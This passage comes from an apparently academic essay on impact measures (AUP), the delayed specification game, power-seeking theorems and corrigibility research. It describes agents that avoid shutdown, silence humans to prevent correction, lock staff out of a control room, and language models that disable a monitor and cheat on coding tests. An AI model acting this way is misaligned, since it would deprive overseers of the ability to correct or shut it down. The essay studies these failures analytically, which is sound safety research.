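In their experiments, an exact version of the future-task agent without a baseline caused no side effects in three test worlds but took the sushi every time. With the baseline, it still caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. On the box puzzles, an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state did no better than one with no extra reward. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network approximation could run on that puzzle but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with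 no extra reward.

### Whether a baseline should matter

The future-task bonus without a baseline is roughly what Theorem 2.9 gives for a prior that treats every goal state alike. An agent that solves the game with that prior would therefore be inclined to take the sushi too. Since the baseline in Proposition 3.3 is a constant, no choice of baseline can remove this inclination.

Someone defending the game can blame the prior. A reward function in the game may value any state, including one in which the diner has eaten. If the prior gave enough weight to functions that value the diner having eaten, taking the dish would be a loss. Krakovna and colleagues' prior contains only goals of the form "reach this state", so the diner's lunch counts for no more than any other arrangement of the restaurant. Relatedly, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) finds that both AUP and future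 tasks protect only the agent's own options.

But the prior may have to be heavily skewed. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two states, in which the first permanently changes into the second unless the agent prevents it. With a discount rate of 0.99, their formula implies that the agent will prevent the change unless it is about 99 per cent sure that its next task lies in the second state. Writing a prior that is right for every dish and diner is close to the work that side effect methods were supposed to spare the designer. Turner and colleagues concede in the 2022 paper that the prior is hard to specify. They see existing methods as ways to get reasonable prefix policies that don't depend much on the prior.

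A baseline avoids some of that work by assuming that the agent can ignore whatever would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues say explicitly that a bad default outcome isn't a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it. The game has no such distinction, since a vase that falls off a shelf by itself is as useless for the next task as one the agent knocked over.

The assumption also causes problems. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway will crash if it does nothing. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted under the name Vika (2020), describes a conflict over timing. Suppose an agent has to open a door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. AUP's stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or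 not it later closes it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. Comparing with inaction from the very start fixes this, but then the agent once again returns the rescued vase to the belt.

An agent solving the game should get both cases right under any prior that generally favours intact vases. It closes the door if doing so takes little effort, and it leaves the rescued vase where it is, because the vase may be useful once the agent receives its true goal.

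Schimpf and Fluri describe a worse failure. If a second, hostile AI would destroy the world if the first one did nothing, the imaginary agent cannot reach any goals. The future-task bonus is then zero whatever the real agent does, which leaves only the unsafe proxy. They ran no experiment, but the result follows from the algorithm.

A baseline is unnecessary within the game. In practice, it stands in for a prior that nobody knows how to write. The theorem takes that prior as given, so it can't show how good a substitute the baseline is.

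### The 2022 experiment

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on the game in the Options and Damage worlds, with the correction fixed at step 10. They compared an AUP agent with one that optimised only the proxy, a reward for standing on the goal square. Each policy's delayed specification score was the true reward it collected before the correction plus $\gamma^{10}V^*_R(s_{10})$, the discounted value of acting optimally from then on. The discount rate was 0.996, λ was 0.01, and the AUP agent had 20 random auxiliary rewards.

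They scored both agents under three kinds of true reward. One was a set of 1,000 random reward functions, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. The others were the intended reward, which is 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect, and that same reward with its sign reversed.

| AUP's score minus the proxy agent's | Options | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random rewards: draws in which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
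| Random rewards: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random rewards: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended reward | 472 | 495 |
| Intended reward reversed | −2 | −20 |

The large numbers come from the discount rate. A permanent loss of 2 points per step adds up to $2/(1-0.996) = 500$, and both side effects are permanent, so an agent that avoids them gains nearly that much. When the designers want the side effect, AUP loses only about 20 points, or 2 per step for ten steps, because it can still push the crate or bump into the human after the correction.

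This asymmetry supports the paper's argument more than anything else in the results. The score is an average over the prior, so the figures can be combined. If the intended reward and its reverse are equally likely, AUP is about 235 points ahead in both Options and Damage. It stays ahead as long as the intended reward's probability is above roughly 0.4 per cent in Options and 4 per cent in Damage.

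The results with random rewards are weaker evidence. Averaged over 1,000 draws, every state's reward is about 0.5 per step, so $\bar R$ is nearly constant and the score measures almost nothing except retained ability. The random rewards also come from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary rewards, which favors AUP. Even so, the mean gain in Options is modest relative to the maximum possible score of 250.

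Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why the Damage results differed. One possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that a patient agent with a random reward will mostly try to reach a good state and stay there. A movable crate gives it more states to stay in. A pacing human keeps changing the state, so sparing the human adds few such states, and the agent can always remove the human later. This would produce a median near zero and a few large gains, as they found.

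### Why the test cannot separate the rules

In the game, the proxy is the average of the possible true rewards, but none of the three test distributions averages to the proxy. The random set averages to a constant, and each of the other two contains only one reward function, so there is no uncertainty about the true reward. The experiment therefore never tests AUP in quite the situation the theorems describe.

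The comparison also lacks the most important agent, one that solves the game. Theorem 2.9 assumes a constant chance of correction, but when the correction date is fixed, the designer can plan backwards from step 10, and these worlds were small enough for exact solvers. Without that agent's score, we can't tell whether AUP came close to the best possible result or only beat an agent that ignores side effects.

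The penalty's weight did not come from the game either. Turner and colleagues multiplied the proxy by $1-\gamma$, or 0.004, so a λ of 0.01 is equivalent to 2.5 on the original scale. For an average wait of ten steps, the formula derived above gives a weight of about 0.97.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues also tested a version of AUP without the absolute value, which penalizes the agent for gains in ability and, as written, rewards it for losses. The game rewards the opposite, yet this version produced the same prefix policies as AUP and so the same scores. The paper doesn't explain why an agent rewarded for losing ability would refrain from wedging a crate in a corner. In *Conservative Agency*, the version that penalized only losses had also passed Options and Damage. All three rules lead to good behaviour in these two worlds, although they treat gains and losses of ability differently,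 so good behaviour there is very weak evidence that the game explains why AUP works.

A better test would need a world where the agent can usefully prepare, like the driver with the tank, or one where things change on their own, like the sushi belt. Turner and colleagues left larger environments such as SafeLife to future work because exact solvers can't handle them, and no later study appears to have computed the score there. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops the method further by replacing AUP's attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ during operation to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. That is a different goal from earning true reward after a late correction.

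## Objections: power-seeking, control over correction and practical use

Even if a method solved the delayed specification game exactly, until the correction the agent would still maximise a sum that includes its own POWER. POWER is the agent's average ability to achieve the goals in the prior, and many AI safety researchers consider an agent that builds up this ability dangerous.

### One quantity, as a danger and as a goal

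In the 2021 paper that introduced POWER, Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies tend to do when the reward function could be almost anything. They took a reward function and reshuffled which states receive which rewards. An action "tends" to be optimal if it is optimal under at least as many of the reshuffled versions as the alternative is.

A small example shows why this leads to power-seeking. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in any of three rooms, each outcome gives a different reward, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The four rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. Being switched off is best in 6 of them, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. Three of the four outcomes require the agent to stay on, so it doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid shutdown.

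Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. They conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from switching them off if they could, and conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also note that under most reward functions it is optimal not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it closes off options. The same incentive to keep options open therefore leads to both the behaviour that side effect researchers want and the behaviour they fear.

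Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish a version of this thesis strong enough to show that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis contains some important truth, but is likely to predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Turner and colleagues had already conceded that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and that designers don't choose reward functions at random.

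These doubts concern whether an agent with some unknown goal would come to seek power. They have little bearing on the delayed specification game, because its objective directly rewards POWER.

Adding a place K to the vase example shows how extreme this can be. K gives no reward, and the agent can enter it only from the start. K leads to two rooms, neither of which the agent can leave once inside. Under each possible goal, one room gives a reward of 2 per step and the other gives −4. Guessing loses reward on average, so the agent should wait in K until it learns the goal, then enter the right room and collect 2 per step.

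After a correction, K is worth $0.9 \times 2/(1-0.9) = 18$. Its POWER is 2, twice that of W, where the vase is whole. When $p = 0.1$, the correction takes ten steps to arrive on average, and waiting for it in K is worth $0.1 \times 18/0.19$, or about 9.47. Waiting in W is worth 6.84, and B, where the vase is broken, is worth 6. The agent therefore goes to K, even though it earns nothing there until the correction. K is the best choice whenever the average wait is under 21 steps.

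K could be a shed full of tools or the building's control room with the staff locked out. The calculation is the same in both cases, because the model contains nobody else whose abilities could shrink. A defender of the game can reply that the two cases would score differently under a sensible prior. If locking out the staff loses the agent more than about 0.26 points per step under either goal, both before and after the correction, the agent prefers W. I think this reply is correct, but it requires the designers to foresee the harm and decide how many points to deduct for it.

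### Whose options the agent keeps

In the game, the agent's POWER does not threaten the human, because the agent will use it for the human's goal as soon as it learns that goal. Other people in the same world have no such assurance. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues give the example of a robot that still has the household's screwdriver when it finishes its job. Keeping the screwdriver may help the robot with future tasks, but it is bad for everyone else who needs one.

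By their definition, a plan has a side effect if it makes another agent's goal unreachable. In their test world, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. If the truck takes the direct route, a beaver can't reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon can't reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that includes cleaning blocks only one of these three goals. The oil doesn't hinder the truck, so a truck that planned only to keep its own future routes open would have no reason to clean.

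Klassen and colleagues suggest weighting each lost goal by the probability that the next agent to act will be the one that has that goal. This is close to the prior in the delayed specification game, except that it covers pairs of agents and goals, and a goal counts as reachable only if the agent that has it can reach it. The method needs a list of the goals that others might have. It works in simple planning problems where nothing changes unless an agent acts, and the other agents wait until the truck has finished.

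*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* goes further by putting the affected person's outcome ahead of the agent's reward. The agent first rules out actions that leave the person worse off than necessary, then picks the one it prefers from the rest. The paper proves that a fixed penalty can't guarantee the same result if the agent's own reward can grow without limit. The game has the same problem because POWER is only one term in a sum. If the rooms off K gave a reward of 20 per step instead of 2, a penalty of 0.26 for locking out the staff would no longer deter the agent. But ruling out harmful actions first relies on a correct model of a small world and a list of harms written by people.

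### What a correction is worth to the agent

All of this depends on the correction arriving, as it always does in the game. Turner and colleagues warn in the 2022 paper that an agent sharing a world with people may prevent them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. They add that an agent that goes too far away may be hard to reach.

An agent that maximised expected true reward would have no motive to prevent a correction, because learning the goal can't lower the reward it should expect. In W, an agent that hears the goal can expect a reward of 9.4. If it knew it would never hear the goal, its best plan would be to break the vase, for an expected reward of $0.4 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.8$. In B, the agent can't act on the goal even if it hears it.

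| Place | Value if the agent hears the goal now | Value if it never hears | Worth of hearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B (vase broken) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| W (vase whole) | 9.4 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| K | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The agent has the most power in K and also the most to gain from listening to the human there. If the human could no longer reach the agent in K, going there would have no value, and an agent that understood this would avoid K.

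But the formula in Theorem 2.9 doesn't account for the difference. Because the rules guarantee that the goal will be announced, the formula counts everything the agent could achieve after hearing it, even in a state where the agent never will. An agent trained on that formula would still value K at 9.47 when its true worth was 0, so it could end up beyond correction without ever having tried to resist it.

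An agent that treats the proxy as its final goal does have a reason to resist correction. Suppose an agent in W values only the reward at B. Without interference, it moves to B and receives 9. If the human first tells it to value W and it complies, it receives none of the reward it values, so it gains by silencing the human. AUP's penalty for gains in ability discourages this, whereas the game rewards such gains.

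The agent might also be able to influence when the correction comes. An agent that wants true reward would try to hurry it. In W, learning the goal at once is worth 9.4, and learning it after the usual wait is worth 6.84, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as about 2.6 points to get an early answer. It might pester the designers or pressure them to decide before they are ready, though the game's rules exclude this.

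### When the human or the prior is wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) doesn't assume that the correction takes effect. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot has the same goal as the human but is unsure whether the action is good.

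Suppose the action is worth 3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 1.8 on average if the human blocks the action exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

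The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. In this example, the robot does better by bypassing a human who decides wrongly more than about 31 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it does better by bypassing a human who has any chance of making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing the human is sometimes right, for instance when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In the delayed specification game the human never announces the wrong goal, so the problem can't come up.

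The robot's beliefs can also be wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies a robot whose reward function has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error. One action is really worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The faulty robot believes that the first action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human says. One time in twenty this loses 50 points, and the expected loss of 2.5 is more than the human can gain in the other cases.

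Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Forcing the robot to obey does help, and lets the human earn 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the places where the button works, it will, and the losses return. Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problem as a sign error. In the vase example, an agent certain that B is the goal has nothing to learn from the human and breaks the vase immediately.

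Carey concludes that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on something smaller and easier to check than an entire prior. This seems to me the most serious objection to relying on the game for safety. People most need to correct an agent when its designers have made a mistake, and a mistake in the prior can remove the agent's reason to obey.

### Deference as a separate requirement

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate requirement. It gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, limiting its impact with a version of AUP, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one, so preserving options is never a reason to interfere with the off-switch.

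For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always asks before acting and leaves the switch alone. But acting without approval counts as a failure, so a person has to approve every action. Nayebi also proves a version for many decisions that allows for errors in learning the objectives, but in the July 2025 paper its conditions are very restrictive. The safety margin for the AUP term can't exceed that term's own weight, yet the theorem requires it to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of all the weights, and that sum is more than four times the AUP term's weight. Both conditions can hold only if the discount rate γ is below 1/9, and an agent with such a low rate gives little weight to anything after its next step.

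Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the agent's goal instead. The agent is first given the ability to refuse any update to its goal without penalty, so it has no reason to block updates in other ways. Its new goal then rewards each action with the value predicted under the old goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent picks the same actions as before but accepts updates.

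Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time under the ordinary goal and 1 per cent under the transformed goal. They cheated about as often under both goals, as expected, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place.

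Hudson's agent and the game's agent have opposite weaknesses. Hudson's agent plans as though no update will ever change its goal, so it has no reason to prepare for one. If its original goal were the average reward in the vase example, it would break the vase at once and then accept a correction that came too late to save it. A designer could try applying Hudson's transformation to the reward function from Theorem 2.9. The agent would then keep its options open and accept updates, but it would still go to K if K happened to be out of the human's reach. Hudson acknowledges this kind of gap, noting that an agent may block a shutdown by accident or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, and suggests work on conservative behaviour, including AUP, as a complement.

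### Whether a precise objective helps anyone build an agent

The November 2022 version of the paper has an appendix on its relevance to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In it, Turner and colleagues call the work "a very small contribution". They say that formally describing the motivation we want doesn't tell us how to train an AI system to have it. They consider learning to reliably train any chosen motivation the field's top technical challenge. In a footnote, they add that treating a reward function as an agent's goal can be misleading, because rewards during training reinforce whatever computation led to them.

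Turner was harsher in a 2022 retrospective on the doctorate, calling AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) but still admiring how well it worked in complicated environments. Krakovna agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion, and had also moved on to other work. The two disagreed about the theory of power-seeking, which Krakovna thought could help researchers design safer systems and persuade others in machine learning that alignment is hard.

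By October 2024, Turner thought that AUP might one day help language-model agents check with people before taking drastic actions, though simply asking them to check might work just as well. Turner doubted that a robot running on a language model would break a vase by taking its instructions too literally, and thought it more likely to misjudge the effects of its movements. The delayed specification game doesn't cover that failure because its agent has a perfect model of the world. Turner had also fantasised about retracting the 2021 power-seeking paper, fearing that readers would use theorems about optimal policies to predict what real training produces.

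These verdicts are a serious objection to using the game to train agents. They are a weaker objection to using it to judge agents, because a designer can compute the delayed specification score of any policy in a small enough world, regardless of how it was trained. The theorems also settled some questions that gridworld tests had left open, such as whether to penalise an agent for becoming more capable while it prepares for an unknown goal.

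Turner's point about common sense also leaves the driver's problem unsolved. A language model may well know that people don't want their vases broken, but even an agent that understood people perfectly couldn't know a destination that the customer hasn't chosen yet.

Getting a system to follow a stated objective may also have become easier since 2022. Hudson changed how often language models disabled a monitor just by describing a formally defined goal in the prompt, although training might instil the goal more robustly. Nobody appears to have tried this with the delayed specification game's objective.
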